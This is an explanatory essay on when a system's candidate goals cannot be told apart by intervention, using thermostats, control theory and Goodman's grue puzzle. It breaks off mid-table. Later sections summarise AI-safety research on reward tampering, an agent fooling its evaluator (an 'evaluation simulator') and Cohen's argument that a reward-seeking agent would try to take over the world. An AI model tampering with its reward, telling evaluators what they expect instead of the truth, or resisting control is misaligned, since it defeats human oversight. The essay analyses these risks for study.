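# Candidate goals that no feasible intervention can separate

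## What makes two candidate goals inseparable?

Many systems hold some condition steady or work towards some result. Examples include a thermostat, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit, and a program that has learned through rewards to find its way around a maze. A candidate goal is any variable or condition that such a system might be pursuing, given how it behaves. An observer can rarely identify the goal from a single observation, since the same behaviour can serve many goals. Observers therefore usually change the surroundings and see what the system continues to bring about. This distinguishes two candidate goals only if, after some change, they require different behaviour. If nobody can make such a change, the two goals are inseparable. Philosophers of science, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all encountered this problem, mostly under other names.

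A thermostat is a simple example. Its controller holds a room at 20 degrees Celsius but can measure the room's temperature, T, only through a sensor, whose reading equals T plus an error, b. The controller heats or cools the room until the reading matches a chosen setting, S, so the room settles at T = S − b. While b is zero, "keep the room at 20" and "keep the reading at 20" both require a setting of 20. If b is zero in every environment that anyone can bring about, no experiment will make the two goals require different settings.

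Now suppose somebody can put a lamp beside the sensor, warming it by 5 degrees without warming the rest of the room. The room goal then requires a setting of 25. The reading goal still requires a setting of 20, which leaves the room at 15.

| Environment | Goal | Setting | Reading | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp (b = 0) | Either | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lamp (b = 5) | Keep the room at 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
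| Lamp (b = 5) | Keep the reading at 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |

A thermostat picks up heat from a nearby lamp or television, so the air conditioner may run longer than it needs to, according to CBS News' *Don't Place Appliances Near Thermostats*.

### Environments, interventions and policies

Structural causal models make this reasoning exact. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses these models, in which an equation determines each variable from other variables and unobserved chance factors. The thermostat needs three equations: b = 0, T = S − b and R = T + b. In each equation, the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse.

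An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. The lamp replaces b = 0 with b = 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that this assumes each equation stands for a separate mechanism, which someone can disrupt without disrupting the rest. The entry also distinguishes setting a variable from seeing its value. Someone who sees a reading of 25 where b is always zero can conclude that the room is at 25, but someone who has just raised the reading to 25 with a lamp cannot.

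Interventions need not fix a variable outright. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, also allow translations, which add a constant to whatever value the variable would have had, and mixtures, which apply different interventions with different probabilities. The lamp is a translation of b by 5 degrees. A lamp on a random timer would be a mixture. Nor does an intervention need a human being behind it, and afternoon sun on the sensor will do as well. An environment, then, is one setting of all these mechanisms, including any change that an experimenter has made. (Invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding a variable's causes, compares environments in much this sense.)

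A policy is a rule that takes the information available to a decision-maker and returns a decision. For the thermostat, a policy is a choice of S. The model represents a goal as a utility function, which gives every result a number, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility. A policy's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the optimal policy's. Let the room goal have the utility −(T − 20)². Since T = S − b, this is highest at S = 20 + b. The reading goal has the utility −(R − 20)², which is highest at S = 20 for any b, because the reading always settles at S.

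Whether the decision-maker knows about the lamp matters a great deal. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the policy is chosen, to which an agent can adapt, from those made afterwards, when the old policy continues unchanged. A thermostat already on the wall never adapts. If a lamp is placed beside it, it will keep bringing the reading to 20 while the room drops to 15. This is very weak evidence for the reading goal, because a designer who cared only about the room, and expected no lamp, would have built the same device. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater converted to cool the room. The existing thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would probably have built a different one had they known. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

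The relevant policies for comparing goals are those that would best achieve each goal if the decision-maker knew which environment it was in. This is an idealisation, as Richens and Everitt acknowledge.

### The definition

Opt(U, e) is the set of policies that are optimal for goal U in environment e. Two goals U and V are inseparable, relative to a set of reachable environments, if Opt(U, e) = Opt(V, e) for every e in that set. A separating intervention changes the environment to one where Opt(U, e) and Opt(V, e) differ. With the lamp on, the only optimal setting is 25 for the room goal and 20 for the reading goal.

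*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest published definition. It defines goal-environment ambiguity as a case where the training objective and some other utility function have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. This ambiguity is a premise of the paper's theorem that no training strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" lead to the same answers throughout training, but to different answers on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

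The formula for ambiguity in training is the same as the one for inseparability, but it covers only training distributions. Goals that are ambiguous in training may still be distinguishable in use or in a later test. In the code example, a colleague who deliberately plants a subtle fault knows the correct label without having to detect the fault, and can use it to distinguish the two goals.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a weaker condition in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their main example, a simulated mouse looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" can stand in for "go to the cheese". They call a maze layout non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. The converse need not hold, because they want to know whether training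 ever penalises pursuing the stand-in goal.

For an observer trying to identify a goal, two candidates are inseparable only when their sets of optimal policies are equal. Suppose b is zero and the candidates are "keep the reading at 20" and "keep the room somewhere between 18 and 22". Every optimal policy for the first is also optimal for the second, so the environment is non-distinguishing with the reading as stand-in. But the sets are unequal. If the controller is optimising anything and settles at 21, the observer can rule out the reading goal, whereas settling at 20 is consistent with both goals. When the sets differ but overlap, the observer may therefore be able to tell the goals apart, depending on what the controller does. With the lamp, the sets have no policy in common, so any optimal policy rules out one of the goals.

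Exact equality is also fragile. If the sensor reads a hundredth of a degree too high, the room goal requires a setting of 20.01 and the reading goal requires 20, so the goals are formally separable. But a controller that pursues the room goal and leaves the setting at 20 loses only 0.0001 of utility, and no real controller is that precise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a threshold to handle this. A layout counts as distinguishing at level C only if some optimal policy for the stand-in falls more than C short on the true goal. Anyone applying the definition of inseparability to a physical system should set a similar threshold and state how large a difference in behaviour the observer can detect.

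### Three strengths of coincidence

Two goals can coincide in the environments met so far, in all reachable environments, or in all possible ones.

Two quantities commonly match in past observations, but this is often weak evidence that they are inseparable. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) point out that the temperature in the small volume of air around an outdoor sensor largely matches the region's mean temperature, as long as people only observe. Heating the sensor breaks the match at once, so a long record of agreement mainly shows that nobody has heated it.

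Ordinary training may fail to separate two goals even when it occasionally includes environments that distinguish them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for goals whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing layouts in training is no greater than the shortfall that the training process tolerates, a policy that heads for the corner in every layout can count as near enough to optimal. They propose using an adversary to select the layouts where the current policy has the most regret, and so to pick out the rare layouts where the cheese is not in the corner. They prove that policies which do well against an ideal adversary of this kind also do well under any later shift among the layouts in the space. The guarantee does not cover layouts outside that space. If every layout available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the adversary has no distinguishing layout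 to select, and they acknowledge that other assumptions may then be necessary.

Two candidate goals are inseparable when they coincide in all reachable environments. More testing of the same sort is then useless, but a new technique might still help, because a tool that separates the goals remains possible even if nobody has one.

No technique can separate two goals that coincide in every possible environment. "Keep the room at 20 degrees Celsius" and "keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit" always agree, since the Fahrenheit figure is by definition 1.8 times the Celsius figure plus 32. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, model a similar case in which the temperature is 35 Celsius, hence 95 Fahrenheit, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 Celsius or above. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 while the Celsius variable keeps its own equation yields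 no solution, because the model has no state in which the two scales disagree. They therefore have to add a new operation that disconnects the Celsius variable from its equation. The Celsius value then moves to 40, and the patient suffers heatstroke.

### Why a separating intervention may be out of reach

Real experiments face several kinds of obstacles. Janzing and Garrido Mejia repeat the standard explanation for why so few causal facts are well established, which is that interventions are often "impossible, costly, or unethical", and add that some are not even well defined. Some of these obstacles make two goals harder to separate than others do.

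Physical law limits which interventions are feasible. Nobody can test how the Moon moves the tides by shifting the Moon and changing nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that perhaps no physical process could do it, because whatever massive object pulled the Moon aside would also pull on the tides. The philosopher James Woodward argues that the question of what would happen still has a good answer, since Newtonian theory supplies one. If that is right, two goals that only a displaced Moon could separate are inseparable for everybody but don't coincide in all possible environments, at least if "possible" means that a well-founded theory can describe the environment coherently. A reader who counts only physically possible environments will put such goals in the same class as Celsius and Fahrenheit. The argument over whether inseparable goals are really one goal depends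 partly on this choice.

A missing technique is a weaker obstacle than a law of nature. To test whether one gene complex takes over when another fails, geneticists can now silence one and vary the other. In 1900 they could silence neither, because the techniques did not yet exist.

Some interventions are technically possible but ruled out by cost or ethics. Warming the temperature sensor in a ward of newborn babies might show which goal its controller has, but it would also chill the ward by 5 degrees. In such cases, the question is often whether a milder intervention would be enough. Dong (2022) notes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that when an ideal intervention is unavailable or unethical, one that leaves a variable's other causes in place may still yield reliable information. For example, an experimenter who cannot fix people's incomes can add a random amount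 to them.

Separating two goals is in one respect less demanding than measuring a causal effect, because the intervention can affect both variables at once. A lamp that warms the room by 1 degree and the sensor by 6 still leaves an error of 5 degrees, so the best setting still differs between the two goals. Showing that two goals are inseparable therefore requires showing both that nobody can change one variable alone and that every change affecting both variables fails to separate the goals.

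The remaining obstacle is a link that holds by definition. To identify one, we can use Janzing and Garrido Mejia's test of whether some other mechanism could replace the one that now maintains the link. A sensor's reading matches the room's temperature because the sensor is good and nothing hot is beside it, and a lamp placed next to the sensor would replace that mechanism. The hours that a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24 by definition, so there is no mechanism to replace.

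However, a definition makes two goals completely inseparable only when each quantity determines the other, as with two temperature scales, or with "work as many hours as possible" and "spend as few hours as possible on anything else". Beckers and colleagues treat total cholesterol, in their simplest version, as the sum of a low-density and a high-density part, so nobody can set the parts to 120 and 70 and the total to 180. But a drug that reduces only the high-density part achieves "lower the total" without achieving "lower the low-density part".

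### Reachable for whom, and when

Except for links by definition and perhaps limits of physics, every obstacle above depends on who is trying to intervene. A tenant may be unable to open the thermostat's locked case, while the manufacturer's engineers can set b to any value on a test bench. The room goal and the reading goal are then inseparable for the tenant but separable for the manufacturer. Dong's notion of a well-defined intervention is similarly relative, since it depends on what a study can identify "given the resources we have".

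Whether two goals are separable can also change over time. Friedl and colleagues make a similar point about observation, using Neptune as their example. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none had observed it as Neptune until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846, turning a hidden variable into an observable one. A new instrument for intervening similarly makes more environments reachable. As the set of reachable environments grows, inseparable goals may become separable, while separable goals stay separable. If access is lost, as when a builder seals the sensor into a wall, separable goals may become inseparable, although the results of earlier tests remain on record.

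A party may also meet an environment it could not have produced. Another example in Friedl and colleagues is a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. During use, the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If the program's goal is to be right about the wind, and it learns of the fault, it will stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. If its goal is to repeat the report, it will answer "no wind". Developers who only had reports from working gauges could not have separated these goals during training, but the fault separates them during use. A party's reachable environments therefore have to include those it will meet as well as those it can arrange, and a claim that two goals are inseparable has to specify the party and the date.

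### Equal variables and equal recommendations

A sufficient condition for inseparability is that two variables X and Y take equal values in every reachable environment, whichever available policy the system follows. For any utility function u of a single value, such as minus the squared distance from 20, u(X) then equals u(Y) in every outcome, so each policy has the same expected utility under both goals. The two goals therefore rank all policies alike and have the same optimal ones. The room and its reading satisfy this condition if b stays at zero throughout.

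The phrase "whichever available policy" matters because it includes policies the controller never follows. Suppose the thermostat's controller can switch the lamp on and off. A setting of 20 satisfies both goals perfectly with the lamp off, but with the lamp on it satisfies only the reading goal, because the room is at 15. The two goals now have different sets of optimal policies, even if the controller never uses the switch and the room and the reading agree for as long as anyone watches.

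The converse fails, because goals can be inseparable even when their variables differ. Suppose one setting controls the temperature of an east room and a west room, and each temperature drifts around the setting by its own random amount, with the same spread. A controller would choose a setting of 20 whether its goal was "keep the east room near 20" or "keep the west room near 20". An observer with a thermometer in each room can see that the two temperatures are almost never equal, but can't tell which room the controller serves. Opening a window in one room would separate the goals. If no window can be opened, and nothing else can affect one room alone, the goals stay inseparable.

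Reward functions, which score each step an agent takes, can also be inseparable. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant changes no optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns a number to every state, and γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Over a long run the added terms cancel, and if Φ is bounded, only −Φ of the starting state remains. No policy can influence the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, one reward function may give a mouse points for each step towards the cheese and deduct points for each step back, while another gives points only on arrival, and the best routes are identical. This holds for any maze layout, so no change to the maze can separate the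 two functions, and in that respect they are like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Other pairs coincide only because of how the maze is built. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes the case of two reward functions that differ only on steps the agent can never take. Every possible run earns the same total under both. Cutting a door in a wall may make one of those steps possible, and the best route may then differ between the two.

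## When does an outcome coincide with its sensor reading?

A room's temperature and its thermometer's reading also coincide only because somebody arranged for them to. In an electronic thermometer, warm air heats a sensing element, the heat changes the element's electrical resistance, and a circuit converts the resistance into a number. The temperature is the outcome, the state of the world that the device measures, and the number is the reading. Each step between them can separately break, drift or respond to something else. Whether someone can separate the goals "bring about the outcome" and "bring about the reading" therefore depends on whether they can interfere with one of those steps.

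Designers usually try to make sure that nobody can separate an outcome from its sensor reading. The reason, which William Powers gave in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), is that a control system controls its input, not its output. When something disturbs the input, the output changes until it has cancelled most of the disturbance. A thermostat does this whether the heat comes from the room or from a lamp beside the sensor. Anyone who wants a steady room must therefore shield the sensor from everything except the room's temperature. Better shielding leaves fewer environments in which the outcome and the reading differ, which makes it harder to tell which of them is the system's goal.

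### Finding out what a system controls

Powers founded perceptual control theory, which holds that people and animals act to keep their perceptions in preferred states. The theory includes a procedure, the test for the controlled variable, for finding out what a system is keeping steady. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on evaluating psychological therapies, describes the steps. The observer guesses which variable the system controls, disturbs it systematically and watches the response. If the system cancels the effects of the disturbance and the variable stays where it was, the guess gains support. Otherwise, the observer tries another guess.

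*Control blindness*, an article on how people misread each other's intentions, uses the temperature of shower water as an example of a controlled variable. Suppose an observer first guesses that the bather wants to keep the handle in one position. That guess fails when somebody runs the hot tap in the kitchen and the bather turns the handle. The observer then guesses that the bather is controlling the water's temperature. The loss of hot water should have cooled the shower by several degrees, but after the bather's adjustment it is almost as warm as before, which supports the second guess.

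Powers's equations show how strongly a system should oppose a disturbance. In the simplest linear case, the system's output is G(r − q), where q is its input, r the preferred value of that input and G the strength of the response. The input is the sum of this output and a disturbance d, so q = G(r − q) + d, which gives q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G). If G is 99, a disturbance that would move an uncontrolled variable by 10 degrees moves this one by only 0.1. The observer should therefore compare the variable's movement with how far it would have moved if the system had done nothing.

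Research on catching a fly ball uses the same reasoning. A fielder has to reach the place where the ball will land, but sees only the ball, from a changing angle. McLeod and Dienes (1996) discuss a variable that Chapman identified in 1968, the tangent of the angle α at which the fielder looks up at the ball. If the ball follows a parabola, tan α rises at a constant rate for a standing fielder if and only if the fielder is where the ball will land.

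After t seconds, a ball with horizontal speed u and total flight time T is at a height of (g/2)t(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and at a horizontal distance of u(T − t) from its landing place. Dividing the height by the distance gives tan α = gt/2u, where α is the ball's angle of elevation seen from the landing place, so tan α grows in proportion to time. The table gives tan α for a ball that starts at 20 metres per second both upwards and forwards. With g rounded to 10, it lands 80 metres away after 4 seconds.

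| Fielder | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing at 80 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Standing at 90 m | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Standing at 70 m | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Running in from 90 m at 2.5 m/s | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The ball's apparent rise slows down if the fielder is standing too far back and speeds up if the fielder is too close. A fielder who runs at the constant speed that keeps the rise steady will reach the landing place when the ball does. In the test, the ball's flight is the disturbance, and the fielder's running opposes it.

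Air resistance keeps real balls from following parabolas, so McLeod and Dienes doubted how far Chapman's analysis applied to catching. In *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes proposed that fielders keep their angle of gaze rising at a decreasing rate and control how fast they must turn sideways to watch the ball. A simulated fielder following this strategy took a path indistinguishable from that of real fielders. A steady rise in the tangent of the gaze angle satisfies the first constraint, but so do other patterns, so the strategy can also apply to flights that are not parabolas.

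These results concern what the fielder controls by running, so they don't show whether the fielder ultimately wants to catch the ball or to keep a certain view of it. In ordinary flights the strategy leads to a catch, so each success supports both answers. Separating the two goals would take a ball whose flight made them conflict.

The test cannot distinguish between two candidate goals when every available disturbance changes both variables together. For example, opening a window cools a room and its sensor by the same amount, and the thermostat cancels both changes. The result supports both the guess that the thermostat controls the room's temperature and the guess that it controls the sensor's reading. To tell which is right, the observer needs a disturbance that affects the two variables differently.

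### Goal or belief?

Even a disturbance that separates an outcome from its sensor reading may not show which of the two is the system's goal, because the system's behaviour also depends on what it believes about the disturbance. Powers mentions a helmsman who remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north and therefore holds the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course. An observer who knew nothing about magnetic north might think the helmsman was steering badly.

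Suppose a ship should head due east, at 90 degrees, and an experimenter hides a piece of iron that makes the compass read 5 degrees too high.

| Helmsman's goal | Knows about the iron? | Compass | Ship's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading of 90 | Yes | 95 | 90 |
| Heading of 90 | No | 90 | 85 |
| Compass at 90 | Yes | 90 | 85 |
| Compass at 90 | No | 90 | 85 |

A helmsman who wants the ship to head east but doesn't know about the iron steers exactly like one who only wants the compass to read 90. If the compass settles at 95, a competent helmsman can't have been pursuing the reading. If it stays at 90, the conclusion depends on how likely the helmsman was to know about the iron. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the two goals and gives a probability of k to the helmsman's knowing. The probability of the reading goal then rises to 1/(2 − k), which is 0.56 if k is 0.2 and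 0.91 if k is 0.9, so the test is weak when the disturbance is well hidden.

A sincere agent can also look partial to an observer who doesn't know its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so disallows a goal that they have accurately reported as onside. A spectator who didn't know about this belief could easily mistake the decision for favouritism.

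The obvious remedy is to tell the system about the disturbance and check that it has understood. Asking may be enough with a person, but the observer usually has to infer other systems' beliefs from their behaviour, which tends to require an assumption about their goals. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which does well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure of its environment. But as Friedl and colleagues note, the proof takes the agent's utility function as given, so an observer who is still trying to identify the goal can't simply apply it. It would help to find a side task on which both candidate goals require the same behaviour, such as locating the iron for a prize that the helmsman would want under either goal.

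Powers argued, more radically, that an organism can organise its behaviour only around its inputs, because they contain every consequence of its actions that could matter to it. On this view, an organism never controls an outcome directly, but its inputs can include more than one instrument's reading. The helmsman who remembers the compass's error controls an estimate of the heading that combines the compass reading with memory. Anything that depends on senses will pursue outcomes through such estimates. The difference between wanting the outcome and wanting a favourable estimate appears when the system can knowingly corrupt the estimate.

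### When the system can reach its own sensor

Some systems can cover, heat or move their own sensors, so their choices can separate the two goals even if no experimenter can get near the equipment.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this possibility for agents, programs that learn to choose the actions that earn them the most numerical reward. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. An agent might make the two differ by altering the program that computes its reward, or by altering the information about the world that goes into that program, for example by covering a sensor. Everitt and colleagues compare altering the reward directly to an experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate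 electrodes in their brains' pleasure centre, and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep.

In the paper's running example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid, and its score is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose a camera does the counting, there is only one diamond, and only the agent can enter the grid. If the agent can only push things, it does best by delivering the diamond alone, whether it is pursuing the true score or the camera's count, since both are then 1. But if the grid also contains a pot of paint that makes a rock look like a diamond, the agent can deliver the diamond and a painted rock, which raises the camera's count to 2 and lowers the true score to 0. The two goals then no longer share an optimal policy, even though no experimenter has touched the camera.

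The choice here is evidence of which goal the system has, because tampering improves the reading more than anything it could do without tampering. The earlier thermostat could switch on its own lamp, but doing so would not have improved its reading, so leaving the lamp off would be consistent with both goals.

Tampering also makes it easier to tell an agent's goal from its beliefs. An agent that paints the rock to raise the count must know what the paint does, so ignorance can't explain its behaviour, although an agent could also spill the paint by accident while exploring. Restraint is harder to interpret, because an agent pursuing the count might leave the paint alone if it expected its developers to notice and switch the agent off.

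Everitt and colleagues provide a way to check whether a design gives an agent any reason to tamper. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. The agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists. A designer who removes every chain through the camera makes the agent safer in this respect, but also removes the choice that could have revealed which goal the agent had.

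### Learning a goal from reward

The agent in the grid already had one goal or the other, but the agent in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) has to learn what its goal is. People send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and it has to work out what that was. The agent may hypothesise that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, so the agent can never, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "disambiguate the message from the referent".

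In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. What Cohen calls the distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, while the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number in the camera's image. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every reward so far.

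The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment can refute the proximal hypothesis in favour of the distal one, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The podcast's hosts suggest that the developers could demonstrate the paper trick during training and mark those rewards as wrong, say by pressing a button. Cohen replies that the data would still fit the hypothesis that the reward is "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button". He leaves open whether enough complications of this kind could lead an agent to dismiss the proximal hypothesis from the start.

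The argument depends on six assumptions, and the first four concern whether the agent will run the experiment. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth the reward lost in getting it. It must not begin with an overwhelming preference for the distal hypothesis, and the experiment must involve little loss of reward. Suppose such an agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1, has 10,000 rewards still to come, and could raise each by 0.2 if it controlled the camera's input. It would run the experiment because its expected gain from finding out is about 200, while covering the camera once would lose it at most 1.

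The other two assumptions are that some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat the people trying to stop it. Cohen concludes that the agent would try to take over the world, because otherwise someone might remove the paper it uses to control its reward.

Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. For a chess program, "winning brings reward" would be a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that simulates chess games, and it would be hard to test the difference by moving pawns. A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, might never find an experiment worthwhile. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. In *The loss of control of AI* (2026), Cohen lists myopia, imitation of humans and pessimism as possible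 solutions, but says that they all appear to make a system less capable.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the idea that trained agents seek reward. One of the podcast's hosts explains the objection with dogs. Instead of training a dog with treats, someone could repeatedly breed from whichever dog in the litter did best at a task. The resulting dogs might be excellent at the task without having learned that there was a reward. Cohen answers that this won't work for every task. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to learn from the score what each game requires. It must therefore treat some observations as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with those observations.

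This reply shows that a versatile agent has to learn from signals such as scores, but it doesn't show what the agent will take those signals to be evidence of. Somebody who tapes over a smoke detector learns that tape silences the alarm, not that the house is safe. Similarly, the experiment with the paper shows what causes the reward, but not what the developers were trying to reward. This makes no difference to an agent that chooses its actions to maximise the signal, and Cohen's argument is strong for that case. The thought experiment doesn't answer the empirical question of whether training will produce such an agent or one that pursues something the signal used to accompany.

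### Honest reporters and evaluation simulators

Friedl and colleagues study a case in which the outcome is the true answer to a question and the sensor reading is an evaluator's best guess at it. The evaluator, which may be a person or an automatic check, rewards a program for each answer that agrees with that guess. The program could be an honest reporter, which gives the answer it considers most probable, or an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer it expects the evaluator to believe.

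The paper's Lemma 1 applies to goals of any sort. Suppose the training objective and a rival goal share their optimal policies in training (goal-environment ambiguity), but in some other environment every optimal policy for the rival does very badly by the objective. An agent that always acts optimally for the rival goal is then also optimal for the objective during training. A training method that might produce any agent with optimal behaviour in training might therefore produce this one, which would do very badly by the objective in the other environment.

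Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator that makes mistakes during training which the program can learn to predict. For example, an engineer who labels code might miss a certain kind of fault nine times out of ten. On code with that fault, the answer "correct" is rewarded 90 per cent of the time and the honest answer only 10 per cent. Any program that behaves optimally in training will call the code correct while believing that it isn't. Training does separate the two goals here, but it rewards the wrong one. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels one piece of code in ten at random, the honest answer is still rewarded more often than the dishonest one. The theorem also assumes that the program's answers don't change the world they describe, so it doesn't cover a program that can tamper with the evidence.

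In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but makes some in at least one other environment. Training feedback then can't distinguish the true answer from the evaluator's, and Lemma 1 implies that the result may be an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Flawless feedback therefore doesn't rule out dishonesty in an optimal program, though predictable mistakes in training would guarantee it.

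Theorem 5.2 also requires training to be indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning those that choose an optimal policy in every training environment. By the paper's definition, training is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A method might nearly always produce honest reporters and still count as indifferent if nobody knew this. The condition is therefore easy to meet, but it also assumes much of what the theorem concludes, since developers who can't rule out any optimal agent can't rule out the simulator. The proof adds that perfect feedback doesn't help them do so. The theorem wouldn't apply to developers who had good evidence, perhaps from inspecting the program's inner workings, that their method favours honest reporters.

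The theorem requires the evaluator to make a mistake in at least one environment outside training, which can be any environment that the causal model can represent, reachable or not. Suppose the evaluator errs only in environments that nobody can bring about or will ever meet. The theorem still holds, and training may still produce an evaluation simulator, but the simulator's answers will be as good as an honest reporter's in every environment that anyone does meet. The simulator counts as dishonest only because the paper defines an honest agent by its policy in every possible environment, including those that never arise. If the evaluator is also right in those environments, the theorem no longer applies.

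Developers will seldom know which of these situations they are in. To show that developers can't trigger an evaluator's mistakes, somebody must first find those mistakes, and the evaluator's records won't show the ones it can't detect. The program's abilities also matter. If a program that judges code can also write it, it may one day produce a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, creating an environment that no developer could have arranged.

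## Can interventions tell a natural feature from a gerrymandered one?

A room's temperature and its thermometer's reading are both ordinary features, and it is fairly clear what would make them differ. But anyone can also join unlike conditions into a gerrymandered feature and use it to define a rival to a goal. If they choose the right conditions, no experiment will ever reach a case where the two goals disagree.

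The model for such constructions is a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date (say, 1 January 2100) and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. People take this record to support the prediction that emeralds first examined in 2100 will be green, but it fits equally well with the prediction that they will be grue, and therefore blue.

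Suppose a program steers a character through the levels of a video game, and each level contains a coin and an exit. The character goes to the coin wherever the designers put it. The obvious candidate goal is "reach the coin". A rival on Goodman's pattern is "reach the exit in any level larger than anyone can ever build, and the coin in every other level".

Let N be the number of squares in the largest level anyone will ever be able to build. In a level with N squares or fewer, both goals give a utility of 1 to a run that reaches the coin and 0 to any other run. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under both goals, so nobody can ever separate them. The designers can rule out "reach the exit" by moving the coin away from the exit, but any level in which they do this has at most N squares, so it can't rule out the gerrymandered goal. The emerald case is easier, because anyone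 alive in 2100 can look at a new emerald.

Someone could produce as many inseparable rivals as they like by replacing the exit in the rival goal with the left-hand wall or the nearest tree. The same trick works for any goal whose environments have some limit that nobody can pass. Inseparability would then be universal and not very interesting, unless the gerrymandered rivals can be excluded.

Most people would exclude the rival goal because it joins two unlike conditions and "reach the coin" does not. Goodman answered the same complaint about "grue" by arguing that whether a term looks disjunctive depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and bleen otherwise", which looks just as disjunctive. In the game, let the "coxit"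 be the coin in levels of up to N squares and the exit in larger ones, and let the "excoin" be the reverse. The rival goal is then simply "reach the coxit", while the original goal becomes "reach the coxit or, in levels too large for anyone ever to build, the excoin".

*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) describes one of the most popular answers to Goodman's puzzle. A green emerald that somebody has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. Similarly, in the game, if a character has just reached the coin in a small level, reaching it in an impossibly large level would still have satisfied the coin goal, but not the coxit goal. This contrast may be a good reason to make predictions about coins rather than coxits. It doesn't help us find out which goal the program has, because a program that pursued the coxit would have behaved identically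 in the small level, and nobody can build the large one to check. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others whatever words people use, which would favour the coin, though not on experimental grounds.

### Two descriptions of the same particles

Interventions don't break the tie, even though designers seem to move coins and not coxits, because in any level that exists, moving the coin and moving the coxit are the same act. Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that a related difficulty affects quite ordinary variables.

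In Spirtes's example, two particles have positions P1 and P2 along a line, and each stays where it is unless something moves it. Spirtes redescribes the positions with two new variables, C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. The new variables keep all the information, because P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3.

| Action | P1 | P2 | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
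| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P1 to 0, leave P2 alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4, leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

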